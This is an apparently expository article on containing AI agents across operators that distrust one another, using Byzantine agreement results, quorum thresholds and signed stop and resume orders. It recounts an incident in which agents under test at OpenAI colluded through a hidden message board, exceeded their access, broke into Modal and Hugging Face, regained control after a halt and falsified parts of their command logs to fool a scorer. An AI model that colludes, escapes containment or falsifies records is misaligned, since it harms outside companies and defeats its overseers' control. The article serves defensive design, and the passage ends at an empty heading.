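# Coordinating AI containment across machines whose operators do not trust one another

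## What containment involves when several operators run the machines

AI containment means limiting what an AI system can do once it is running, by stopping it, isolating it from other systems, or taking away something it needs to work. The systems discussed here are AI agents, programs in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses its own next step and carries it out with software tools. Many agents can start further agents and hand them part of the job. When one company owns every machine, containment is an internal matter. It becomes a coordination problem when an agent runs in one company's data centre, holds keys to another company's service and has started helpers on hardware owned by a third party. No single company can then stop everything, and each has reasons to doubt the others, because a partner's machines may be compromised, or the partner may be lying or may not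 answer.

A node is a machine, or a group of machines, that one organisation (the operator) controls and that can run or block AI workloads. The operator's trust domain is the set of machines and keys that it controls and vouches for. Its administrators can command machines inside the domain but can only send requests to those outside it. A containment action is a step that limits what an AI system can do. An enforcement point is the component that carries out that step, such as a network gateway, a network card or a hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer). Operators who want to act together exchange stop orders, which are signed messages telling nodes to apply a containment action, and later resume orders, which lift it.

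### What each action stops, and what it leaves running

Four containment actions cover most cases. None of them removes an agent system completely.

| Containment action | Usual enforcement point | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a process | Operating system, hypervisor, or the program that launches agents | The agent's current run | Agents it started elsewhere, jobs already in a queue, accounts and files it created, and any scheduler that will launch it again |
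| Revoke a credential | The service that issues or checks the credential | New access to that service | The process itself, its other credentials, data it has already copied, and sessions that the service does not recheck |
| Cut a network link | Gateway, firewall or network card | Traffic over that path | Processes on both sides of the cut, and traffic over any path that the cut missed |
| Deny computing power | Data-centre scheduler, cloud account or power supply | Every workload on those machines, healthy ones included | Copies of the system on other operators' machines, and stored model files |

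Some containment actions are easier to undo than others, which matters when an alarm may be false. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for containing groups of agents. It can place a hold on a task, on the task's outgoing messages or on a queued event, and the controller can lift the hold. It can also permanently revoke a permission or credential, which means withdrawing it before it would have expired.

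### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report gives a timeline to the minute. The other account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, and one from Redwood Research. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

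Each agent was supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity exercise. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to the exercises, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage late on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service that supplies software packages. Agents had also been leaving messages for one another there. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version, with the messages removed, came up at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and the exercises resumed on 7 July.

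Agents had reached the public internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The halt had cleared the old messages and closed the known holes, but it left in place the conditions that had produced the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained these agents during the weeks when the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. The exercises were also the same. The set contains 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

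The agents then moved beyond OpenAI's trust domain. On 9 July they gained control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and began to store files in a user's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name. On 11 July, at 16:07 UTC, they ran their first command on a Hugging Face production machine. They went from one such machine to administrative access across several of the company's computing clusters in under 13 hours. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents in the attack.

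The stops that followed were all partial. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents ended at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but could not establish which one. Other agents carried on. That evening they joined Hugging Face's private network, and shortly after midnight they downloaded source code. On 13 July Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out and asked Modal to remove them from the customer's application. This took away the agents' access, but Hugging Face could not stop their processes, which were running at OpenAI. METR quotes agents that noticed their keys had stopped working and waited for service to return.

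Hugging Face also did not know whose agents they were. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, five more days passed before OpenAI publicly named its own models. Exercises at OpenAI continued in the meantime. An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July started the investigation that identified whose agents they were, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying host machine. In a separate run that day, agents built on a different model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

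The two investigations were linked on 20 July, when OpenAI told Hugging Face about credentials it had found among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. OpenAI then blocked the exercise altogether. By 23 July its staff reported that every workload of the model family was shut down. Six days later they found one more saved version of the model, with light traffic, and shut that down too.

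OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task type. These tools might well have shortened the part of the incident inside OpenAI, but they would not have reached the Modal customer's application or the Hugging Face machines, which were in other trust domains. The case was also easy in one respect, because neither account suggests that any of the companies misled another.

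### Faults, quorums and partitions

Coordination also has to survive machines that depart from the agreed protocol. Computer scientists call any such departure a Byzantine fault, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan of attack although some of them may be traitors. A machine that merely crashes stops sending messages. A Byzantine machine may also send false messages or commit equivocation, which means sending conflicting signed statements to different nodes. The term describes behaviour regardless of motive. A dishonest operator's machine and an honest operator's machine under an intruder's control can send exactly the same false messages.

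In the July incident, some agents faked part of the record of their own commands. METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI is more reassuring about its own logs, reporting that it observed no tampering attempt that altered what its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but even if OpenAI's is right, another operator would be unwise to accept "our logs show the agent has stopped" as proof.

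Designers of such systems write n for the number of nodes and f for the largest number of them that they assume to be faulty. A quorum is the number of nodes that must agree for a decision to count. Suppose f is 2 and a stop order needs signatures from three different operators. At least one signature must then come from an honest operator, so two faulty nodes cannot order a stop alone. Raising the quorum makes a false order harder to produce but a genuine one easier to block, because faulty nodes can refuse to sign.

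A partition is a network failure that leaves some nodes unable to reach others, though the nodes on each side may be working perfectly. To the nodes on the other side, a cut-off node looks the same as one that has crashed or one that is ignoring its messages, and waiting longer does not show which it is.

Under these conditions, a protocol should guarantee safety, which in this technical sense means that nothing forbidden happens, and liveness, which means that what is required eventually happens. For containment, safety might require that no node obeys a forged stop order, or that no node restarts an agent without a valid resume order. Liveness requires that every honest node eventually carries out a genuine stop order. A node that ignored all messages would never obey a forgery, but it would be useless because it would also ignore genuine orders. The two properties conflict when a network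 partition cuts off a node. A hospital server that has lost contact can keep its agents running and perhaps miss a stop order, or halt them and perhaps interrupt care for no reason.

A guarantee that containment will take effect "in the end" is also too weak. At Hugging Face, a stop that took effect after 13 hours would have come after the agents had gained administrative access to several clusters. A useful guarantee therefore needs a time limit, and messages between nodes cannot provide one during a partition.

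### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

The right response also depends on why control failed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, which has structural causes. For example, agents may interact faster than people can supervise them, or begin to coordinate in ways that nobody designed.

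Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. Operators prepare these interventions in advance, and they trip automatically and reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Adversarial incidents call for a planned series of escalating measures, and somebody with authority decides on each one. The series begins with closer monitoring and targeted isolation, moves up to network shutdowns and the denial of computing power, and in the most severe class reaches power supplies and factories. The argument for treating the two differently is that an adversary adapts to each countermeasure, while an accident ends once somebody breaks the coupling between the systems. Gruetzemacher adds that containment only halts an incident, so operators who relax it before they have removed the threat return to the conditions they started from.

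This is a conceptual framework for catastrophes, and nobody has tested it on one. The July incident was far smaller, but it is hard to classify as accidental or adversarial. Its cause looks accidental, because nobody designed the agents' coordination, and in the cases METR saw, the agents that reasoned about falsifying their records wanted to fool an automated scorer, not human overseers. But after OpenAI broke the coupling on 6 July, agents rebuilt it within three days, which is the kind of adaptation that is supposed to mark an adversary. Between 5 and 7 July, OpenAI in effect used something close to a breaker with a quick reset, and it failed. For agents this capable, it seems wiser to let the breaker trip automatically but to reset it only by deliberate decision, once someone understands the cause.

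Official advice has started to cover the tripping half of containment, the ability to stop agents. On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that build or operate AI agents, to be replaced later by formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agent's access to the network and to the infrastructure that runs the model. The NCSC also recommends a distinct identity for each agent, short-lived credentials where possible, and named people responsible for operating agents. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* also reports the advice on halting agents, describing it as an ability to "pull the plug" rapidly.

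An organisation can take all of these measures inside its own trust domain. They would give each operator a working switch, but they do not address how one operator could get another to use its switch.

### Seven operators and one agent system

Suppose, for example, that seven operators jointly run a service that looks after patients at home. Its agents read measurements from devices in the home, book nurses' visits and alert hospital staff. The hospital groups use edge servers, which are computers on their own premises.

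| Operator | What it hosts | What it can do alone | What carries on if nobody else acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | Agents that plan work and start other agents | Halt those agents | Agents they have already started in hospitals and homes |
| Cloud B | Shared patient records and the service that issues credentials | Revoke credentials | Running processes, with the data they already hold |
| AI laboratory | The large model that most agents query | Refuse their queries | Scheduled jobs, and agents that use a small local model |
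| Hospital group 1 | Edge servers with agents that book visits | Halt its own servers | Everything outside its buildings |
| Hospital group 2 | Edge servers with agents that raise alerts | Halt its own servers | Everything outside its buildings |
| Telecoms network | The links between the others, and agents that manage traffic | Cut links | Agents on both sides of each cut, now harder to reach with a stop order |
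| Device maker | 100,000 home devices, each with a small agent | Send a halt command to the devices | All agents elsewhere, and any device that is switched off or offline |

Each operator counts as one node, so n is 7, and the example assumes that up to two may be faulty, so f is 2. Seven is the smallest group in which standard agreement protocols can tolerate two Byzantine members, under a rule usually written n ≥ 3f + 1. The device maker also counts as one node, though a stop has to take effect on 100,000 separate machines. A single hacked device does not make the maker faulty. If an intruder steals the key the maker uses to sign commands, the whole fleet may turn hostile, but the number of faulty operators rises by only one.

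Suppose an agent in Cloud A begins to change patients' records without permission. Cloud A halts it and asks the other operators to stop everything connected with it. The two faulty operators are Cloud B, which says it has revoked the agent's credentials but still accepts them, and the device maker, which tells hospital group 1 that it supports the stop and tells hospital group 2 that it does not. Hospital group 1 is honest, but a storm has since cut its connection, so it cannot confirm that it has stopped or check with hospital group 2 what each was told. Hospital group 2's alert agents are still running on records that may be wrong. Cloud A has asked the group's staff to halt them, the device maker opposes this, and hospital group 1 does not answer.

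## What must still be assumed when nodes are not trusted

In the seven-operator example, hospital group 2 has heard contradictory things from its partners and cannot tell which of them is lying. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since about 1980. Their protocols let honest nodes act together without first finding out who is dishonest, but only under assumptions about how many nodes are faulty, how fast messages travel, who holds which keys, and what a machine does when it receives an order to stop. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the guarantee that depends on it fails.

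### A limit on the number of faulty nodes

Honest operators have to assume that at most f nodes are faulty. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) showed that f must be less than a third of the group when messages carry no signatures.

The smallest case has three members. Suppose Cloud A sends an order to both hospital groups. Hospital group 1 receives "stop", but hospital group 2 reports that Cloud A told it to carry on. Hospital group 1 can't tell whether hospital group 2 is lying or Cloud A sent two different orders, because it sees the same messages in both cases. Since Cloud A may be honest, hospital group 1 has to obey the order it received. If hospital group 2 is honest, it has to carry on for the same reason. So when Cloud A is the liar, two honest hospital groups do opposite things. The result extends to larger groups. If six operators could tolerate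 two faulty ones among them, then three operators could tolerate one faulty member by each playing two of the six parts, but the three-member case shows that they can't.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, reach the same limit by counting replies. Their argument is for a network without dependable time limits, and there it holds even if every message carries a signature. With n = 7 and f = 2 it runs as follows:

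1. Two operators may never answer, so the group has to be able to decide after n − f = 5 replies.
2. The two that did not answer may be honest operators on slow connections. Both faulty operators may therefore be among the five that replied.
3. Only n − 2f = 3 of the replies are then certain to be honest, and these must outnumber the f = 2 faulty ones.
4. So n − 2f > f, which gives n > 3f, or n ≥ 3f + 1 in whole numbers. For f = 2 the smallest possible group is seven.

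With six operators, the group could wait for only four replies. Two of those might be false, which would leave the honest replies tied with the false ones.

Requiring signatures from five of the seven operators also prevents contradictory decisions, provided at most two operators are faulty. Any two groups of five share at least three members, so at least one shared member is honest, and an honest operator does not sign both "stop" and "carry on". With three faulty operators, this protection fails. The four honest operators might split two against two, and the three faulty ones could sign with both sides, giving each side a valid quorum of five. The faulty operators could also refuse to sign anything, and then neither decision could get five signatures.

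An emergency line running to every site would not solve the problem. Lamport and colleagues point out that even if all the machines read the same wire, a faulty sender can put a marginal signal on it, which some machines read as on and others as off. They add that agreement ensures only that honest machines use the same information, so seven operators can agree on a stop that a broken sensor has triggered.

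The limit f applies to operators, not agents. In PBFT, Castro and Liskov's protocol, the computers that run the shared service are separate from the clients that use it, and safety holds however many clients are faulty. An attack by hundreds of agents, like the one on Hugging Face, would not exceed a limit of two faulty operators unless the agents gained control of three operators' nodes or signing keys.

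### Signatures and message timing

Signatures appear to get round the limit. If the device maker signs "I support the stop" for one hospital group and "I oppose it" for the other, the two groups can compare messages and see that it has lied. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with signatures, honest nodes can agree no matter how many of the others are faulty. In their algorithm, each recipient countersigns an order and passes it on. The order goes through enough nodes that at least one honest node must have handled it and sent it to everybody. All honest nodes then hold the same set of orders and apply the same rule to choose between them.

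This works only if each node knows when to stop waiting for messages, which requires a known maximum delay. Nobody can promise one on the internet. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) covers networks with slightly better timing than the worst case. Either a maximum delay exists but nobody knows it, or the maximum is known but holds only after some unknown moment. In both cases the requirement goes back to 3f + 1, with or without signatures. The table applies the paper's results, and the earlier ones it collects, to f = 2.

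| What faulty nodes can do | Nodes needed if the maximum delay is known | Nodes needed if it is unknown, or holds only from an unknown moment | Nodes needed if there is no maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, but not lie | No minimum | 5 | No number is enough |
| Lie, but not forge signatures | No minimum | 7 | No number is enough |
| Lie, with no signatures in use | 7 | 7 | No number is enough |

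Their proof shows why signatures stop helping. Without the AI laboratory, the example has six operators. The two clouds want to stop, the two hospital groups want to carry on, and the telecoms network and the device maker are faulty. Since any two operators may have crashed, the clouds must be able to decide without hearing from the hospital groups, and vice versa. If messages between the clouds and the hospital groups are slow, the two faulty operators can tell the clouds that they favour stopping and tell the hospital groups that they favour carrying on. The clouds see exactly what they would see if the hospital groups had crashed, so they stop. For the same reason, the hospital groups carry on. Every signature is genuine, and neither side can detect the contradiction until they can communicate again. With the AI laboratory as an honest seventh member, each side needs five signatures, and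 only one side can get them.

Dwork and colleagues reject treating any node that misses a time-out as faulty, because if the time-out is too short, every node may soon count as faulty, and a protocol guarantees nothing about what faulty nodes decide. Castro and Liskov describe how an attacker could exploit this rule by slowing down honest nodes, or the links between them, until the rest of the group expels those nodes. This is generally easier than breaking into an honest node. PBFT therefore never relies on timing for safety and needs reasonably prompt messages only to make progress.

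One of Dwork and colleagues' protocols for signed messages reaches a decision within 4(n + 1)(n + Δ) processor steps after the network settles, where n is the number of nodes and Δ is the maximum message delay in steps. For seven nodes, that is 32 × (7 + Δ) steps. The operators can calculate this limit in advance, but they do not know when the network will settle, so they cannot promise that an emergency stop will be agreed within, for example, ten minutes of the alarm.

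Honest nodes also need a route to one another that no faulty node controls. Lamport and colleagues proved that if traitors relay every message between two loyal generals, nobody can guarantee that the two will obey the same order. In the example, the telecoms network counts as only one node towards f, but if it is faulty it can cut all the honest operators off from one another. Unless they have a second route, such as a satellite link or another carrier, the calculation for seven nodes is of little use.

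### What the 1985 impossibility result rules out

The last column of the table comes from *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. In this 1985 paper, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if a network has no time limits and even one node may crash, no protocol can guarantee that the others will ever reach a decision. People often cite the result more broadly, as proof that distributed agreement is impossible. The theorem holds even when no node lies and every message arrives correctly, exactly once. But a message may take any length of time, and without synchronised clocks the nodes cannot use time-outs, so they cannot tell a crashed node from a slow one.

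The proof first shows that some starting position leaves both outcomes possible. Starting positions can be arranged in a line, from one that must end in "carry on" to one that must end in "stop", so that neighbours differ in only one node's opinion. If every position had a fixed outcome, two neighbours somewhere in the line would have different outcomes. But if the node whose opinion differs between them crashed before sending anything, the other nodes could not distinguish the two positions, so the outcome cannot be fixed in both. The second half of the proof shows that, whichever message is due next, some order of events delivers it and still leaves both outcomes open. If events keep happening in such an order, the nodes never decide.

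So under these conditions, no protocol can guarantee that operators will reach a joint decision on whether to stop or carry on. A protocol can still avoid contradictory decisions while it waits, and the theorem does not imply that such protocols usually fail. Fischer and colleagues mention two ways forward, making realistic assumptions about timing or accepting a decision that comes with probability 1 instead of with certainty. They also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if most nodes are alive at the start and none dies along the way, though the second condition is hard to meet in an emergency.

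A simple emergency stop avoids the theorem. Fischer and colleagues consider only protocols in which both outcomes can occur, which excludes the trivial protocol that always gives the same answer. If each honest node halts on any valid stop order and passes it on, the nodes are not choosing together between two outcomes, and every honest node that the order reaches will halt, regardless of the sequence in which messages arrive. The rule does not guarantee how soon they will halt. It also works only for stopping. If operators can issue resume orders too, two honest nodes that receive a stop and a resume in different sequences may end up in different states.

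### Clocks and keys

Reliable time-outs require more than a maximum message delay. In *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer found, as Dwork and colleagues report it, that agreement also requires a limit on how much faster one node can run than another.

Lamport and colleagues explain that detecting a missing message by time-out requires a limit on how long messages take and on how far honest nodes' clocks differ. Suppose a message takes at most 2 seconds to prepare and deliver, and honest nodes' clocks never differ by more than 1 second. If an honest node should begin a message at noon by its own clock, the receiver can conclude at 3 seconds past noon by the receiver's clock that no message is coming. A receiver whose clock is an hour fast will wrongly conclude that punctual, honest nodes have failed to answer. Clocks drift, so nodes have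 to resynchronise them regularly, and doing this with faulty nodes in the group is as hard as the original agreement problem.

Lamport and colleagues proved that, without signatures, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if the loyal ones need only attack within ten minutes of one another, rather than at an exact moment. The same reasoning applies to a stop that every site should carry out at roughly the same time. A dishonest operator can also set its own clock wrong, so a lease (a permission that lapses unless renewed) restrains that operator only if an honest party checks the expiry time.

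Signatures depend on keys staying secret. Castro and Liskov count a node as non-faulty only if it follows the protocol and no attacker can forge its signature. An operator whose key has been stolen therefore counts as one of the f faulty nodes the protocol can tolerate, even if its staff and machines behave correctly. In the example, Cloud B and the device maker are already faulty, so theft of the telecoms network's key would take the group past its limit. Key theft is a realistic risk with AI agents, since they read hundreds of stored secrets during the July incident.

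An attacker may not need the signing key. Lamport and colleagues note that anyone who has seen a signed message can reproduce its signature, and they recommend sequence numbers so that no two messages are the same. Without sequence numbers, an agent that had kept a copy of last month's resume order could present it again after this month's stop order.

### Independent failures

Tolerating only two faulty operators out of seven means assuming that three will not fail together. Suppose each operator independently has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. The probability is then 69.8% that none are compromised, 25.7% that exactly one is, 4.1% that exactly two are, and about 0.4% that three or more are.

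Now suppose that three of the seven operators depend on one supplier, perhaps for the software that manages their servers, and that an attacker who compromises the supplier gains control of all three. If the chance of that is also 5%, the chance of losing three or more operators is at least 5%. If attackers can reach those three only through the supplier, each still has a 5% chance of being compromised, but the group's chance of exceeding its limit is about 13 times higher than before.

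Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* that designers should stop treating f, the maximum number of faulty nodes, as a fact and calculate probabilities instead. They calculate that PBFT on seven nodes has a 99.997% chance of being both safe and live if each node independently has a 1% chance of failing. They assume independence to keep the calculation simple, but argue that real faults cluster around software updates, unexpected changes in workload and newly discovered vulnerabilities. The 99.997% is therefore better read as what seven nodes could achieve in favourable conditions.

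They also suggest giving different parties different probabilities, such as a lower one for a partner with a long-standing contract and a higher one for a member from an enemy state. This is more informative than a single f, but someone has to estimate each probability. Data centres have years of records on disk failures, but no comparable record exists of operators lying during an AI incident, so the 5% used here is only illustrative.

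Castro and Liskov recommend making failures more independent by giving each node different implementations of the service and of the operating system, a different root password and a different administrator. Separate companies will usually have separate administrators, but may well use the same cloud software and the same AI model.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running 3f + 1 AI modules in parallel and acting only on what a quorum of them agrees on. It recommends that the modules differ in architecture, training data and hardware, and ideally come from several vendors, because identical copies could all make the same mistake. Operators who use AI to help decide whether to sign a stop order face the same risk. If five of the seven relied on the AI laboratory's model to assess an alarm, one prompt that fooled the model could produce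 five wrong votes, which the other two operators could not outvote.

### An enforcement point that obeys

Suppose no more than two operators are faulty, the operators' keys are safe, messages arrive, and the honest operators agree to stop the agent. We must still assume that the machine running the agent will carry out the order. That assumption is false for a dishonest operator's machine, and no agreement protocol can change that.

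The first premise is that a protocol binds only the nodes that follow it. In Lamport and colleagues' definition of the Byzantine generals problem, all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, but traitors "may do anything they wish". A protocol that tolerates two faulty nodes in a group of seven guarantees only the behavior of the other five.

The second premise is that a dishonest operator controls its own machines, including the hypervisor, network cards and power supply. It can alter the software that is supposed to carry out stop orders, copy the agent to another machine before complying on the first, or falsely claim to have complied. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes such a false claim in SAGA, a system that registers AI agents and enforces their owners' rules about which agents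 may contact them. A compromised component can discard an owner's request to revoke an agent and still acknowledge it.

The other operators therefore cannot make that node stop. They can only isolate it by refusing to deal with it, which means their enforcement points cut off what the process needs from outside. The process itself may keep running, unlike when a node stops by compliance and its own enforcement point ends the process. In the July incident, OpenAI stopped its agents by compliance, whereas Hugging Face could only isolate them.

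Replication does not close this gap, though it can protect revocation. Laws and colleagues also designed a version of SAGA that copies the central service across enough machines to satisfy the 3f + 1 rule. If at most f copies are compromised, the honest copies can outvote any that ignore a revocation. This version has roughly 1% of the original system's throughput for the most common requests, and it does not stop a compromised copy from leaking data. Replication works for revocation because several machines can hold the same list of valid credentials, but a running process exists on one operator's machine, where there is no honest copy to outvote the operator.

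Agreement is still useful for isolation. Castro and Liskov point out that in PBFT all honest clients see a withdrawal of access rights consistently, so an attacker cannot find an honest party with a different list. In the example, the honest operators could agree to reject every credential that Cloud B issues. The AI laboratory could refuse queries from Cloud B, and the telecoms network could drop its traffic. An agent inside Cloud B that relied on the laboratory's model could then do little, but one with a small local model could keep working through the patient records it already held.

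Isolation also harms the honest operators. Cutting off Cloud B would leave nurses and other hospital staff without the shared patient records unless somebody else had a copy. A group's threat to isolate a member is less credible when the group depends more on that member.

Honest operators must also be able to trust their own enforcement points. If agents took over the machine that runs an honest operator's gateway, as they did with a host machine at OpenAI, that operator might report in good faith that it had cut the link while traffic kept flowing. The operator would then count as one more faulty node in the protocol.

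### Whether tamper-resistant hardware changes the argument

One objection to the second premise is that a manufacturer could build a chip that the machine's owner cannot reprogram and that halts an AI workload when it receives a valid stop order. A dishonest operator would then no longer control the hardware that carries out the order. Processors with related protections already exist. Frank and colleagues mention Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, and two services that use such hardware to defend against compromised machines, Azure Confidential Ledger and Signal's key recovery service.

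The objection is partly right. Such a chip would stop an operator that would ignore an order but couldn't attack the chip physically, and it would hinder a remote intruder. But an operator could still run the agent on an ordinary machine, and the others could respond only by refusing to deal with machines that lack the chip, which is isolation again. The operator could also block the stop order before it reached the chip, so the chip would have to halt the workload whenever its permission to run was not renewed.

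The main reply is that trust has moved to the chip's manufacturer, which must design the chip correctly, protect the keys built into it and resist pressure to make exceptions. The group also depends on physical security, because the chip sits in a building owned by the operator it is meant to restrain, and that operator can take as long as it likes to attack it. Frank and colleagues describe discoveries of vulnerabilities in these architectures as sadly frequent, and warn that each one raises the risk of attacks across a whole platform.

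Without the chip, each operator's dishonesty is largely a separate risk. If all seven operators install the same chip and relax their other precautions because of it, one flaw could let a single attacker control them all. To keep any one flaw within the limit of two operators, no manufacturer could supply more than two of them, so the group would need at least four manufacturers. That may be difficult to arrange for data-centre processors.

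## Who may order a stop, and who may lift it

Even an enforcement point that works perfectly needs a rule for telling valid orders from invalid ones. Requiring more signatures blocks more false orders but also more genuine ones, so the seven operators need a threshold between one and seven signatures, and a higher threshold for restarting than for stopping.

### A false stop and a missed stop

A stop mechanism can fail by leaving a dangerous agent running (a missed stop) or by halting a harmless one (a false stop). Both errors can happen even with an escalator's red stop button, which anyone may press. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of a station escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator,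 and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without cause can also injure people, because the escalator stops immediately.

The level of suspicion that should justify a stop depends on how much harm each error would do. Let p be the probability that the agent is dangerous, M the harm from a missed stop and F the harm from a false one. Stopping does less harm on average when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

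If failing to stop a dangerous agent would do 99 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, the group should stop the agent as soon as the probability of danger exceeds 1%, and restart it only when at least 99% sure that it is safe. An operator would then sign a stop order to say roughly that they can't rule out danger, which they can do within minutes on thin evidence. Signing a resume order would take an investigation, because it means that they have checked and the agent is safe.

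The ratio of harms varies within one service. Staff can use the telephone if the agents that book nurses' visits stop for an hour, but a patient may die if hospital group 2's alert agents stop for that long. Where the two harms are about equal, the dividing line rises from 1% to 50%.

### How many signatures each order needs

In k-of-n signing, each of n parties has its own key, and an order is valid once k of them have signed the same text. Each node keeps a list of the seven public keys, checks every signature against it, and counts each operator only once.

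Suppose two of the seven operators are faulty (f = 2, n = 7) and an order needs k signatures. Then k must be at least f + 1 = 3, so that the faulty operators cannot issue an order alone, and at most n − f = 5, so that they cannot block one by refusing to sign. At least k − f of the signers are honest, which means at least one, two or three honest signers when k is 3, 4 or 5.

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice matters. Suppose the two faulty operators sign every false order and refuse every genuine one. Each of the five honest operators independently has a 10% chance of believing a false alarm, and an 80% chance of being reachable and recognising a real danger.

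| Signatures required | Honest operators that the faulty pair must deceive | Chance that a false stop succeeds | Chance that the group misses a genuine stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 41% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 8.1% | 26% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 67% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.05% | 100% |

If the group required five signatures for both orders, it would miss two out of three genuine stops. If it required three for both, the faulty pair could restart a dangerous agent by deceiving a single honest operator, with a 41% chance of success at each attempt. Requiring three signatures to stop an agent and five to resume it avoids the worse error in each case. For a group of n = 3f + 1 operators, the general rule is f + 1 signatures for a stop and 2f + 1 for a resumption.

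Requiring five signatures to lift a stop guarantees that at least three signers are honest, which is a majority of the five honest operators. It also protects a well-founded stop. If three honest operators ordered it, the other two honest operators and the two faulty ones can supply only four signatures, so at least one of the three must agree to lift it.

These thresholds make restarts slow. If the two faulty operators refuse to sign, the five honest ones can still reach both thresholds, but a restart then needs all five. If each has an 80% chance of being reachable and satisfied that the agent is safe, all five will sign at the first attempt only 33% of the time. While the storm keeps hospital group 1 offline, the honest operators can't restart anything without a faulty operator's signature. The operators can try again later, and the delay is worth accepting where a missed stop is by far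 the worse error.

A valid stop order with three signatures can also exist alongside a valid resume order with five. Each resume order should therefore name the stop order it lifts, so that it can't cancel a later stop order.

Threshold signatures are a more compact way to collect approvals. The operators hold shares of one signing key, and any k of them, but no fewer, can produce a signature together. Each of the 100,000 home devices then needs to check only one short signature against one public key. The group fixes k when it creates the shares, so stopping and resuming need separate keys. In many schemes the finished signature doesn't show who took part, which is a drawback when somebody has to answer for a false stop. The operators could exchange individual signatures, keep them as a record, and send the devices the threshold signature.

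### A test of the signature check

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, built and tested a k-of-n system for AI agents. Its signers decide only what happens after a halt. The agent halts automatically when a monitor finds its behaviour has drifted too far from a baseline. If an automatic recovery routine can't resolve the halt, a registered person must sign a decision to resume, to refuse, or to reset the baseline.

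The experiment with several signers registered three people and ran 1,000 events in each of seven scenarios. In three scenarios, the order had exactly as many genuine signatures as the threshold required (one, two or three). In two others, it was one signature short. In the sixth, an attacker who controlled one genuine key forged a second signature, and in the seventh, the same person's signature appeared twice. The software gave the expected result in all 7,000 events, but repeating a scenario adds little evidence because a signature check gives the same result every time.

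The experiment tests the signature logic but not the honesty of the signers. Fernandez's threat model excludes signers whose keys an attacker has obtained. No scenario includes two dishonest signers when the threshold is two, although their order would have passed every check.

Another of the paper's experiments shows that a valid signature reveals little about the judgement behind it. In a simulation with 3,812 halts, automatic recovery resolved 2,012 and the other 1,800 needed a signed decision. A fixed rule made these decisions in place of a person. It approved all 1,800 restarts with one setting, but with a stricter setting it approved 1,037, refused 727 and reset the baseline in 36 cases. In both runs, the system counted every halt as properly resolved.

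Fernandez suggests setting k at half of n, rounded up, plus one. For seven operators with f = 2, this gives five, the same as 2f + 1. For ten operators with f = 3, it gives six, which guarantees signatures from only three of the seven honest operators, so the formula is not a safe substitute for calculating k from f.

The paper's tests of old and repeated messages are more useful. The software accepts a signed decision for 300 seconds, and it correctly accepted one 299 seconds old and rejected one 301 seconds old. But when Fernandez submitted the same decision 1,000 times within that window, the software accepted it every time. After it began keeping a list of accepted decisions, it accepted only the first submission. A node therefore has to record which resume orders it has carried out, and that record should survive a reboot. A five-minute limit would also be wrong for stop orders, because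 a node that reconnected after a storm would reject a genuine order sent more than five minutes earlier.

### False stops as an attack

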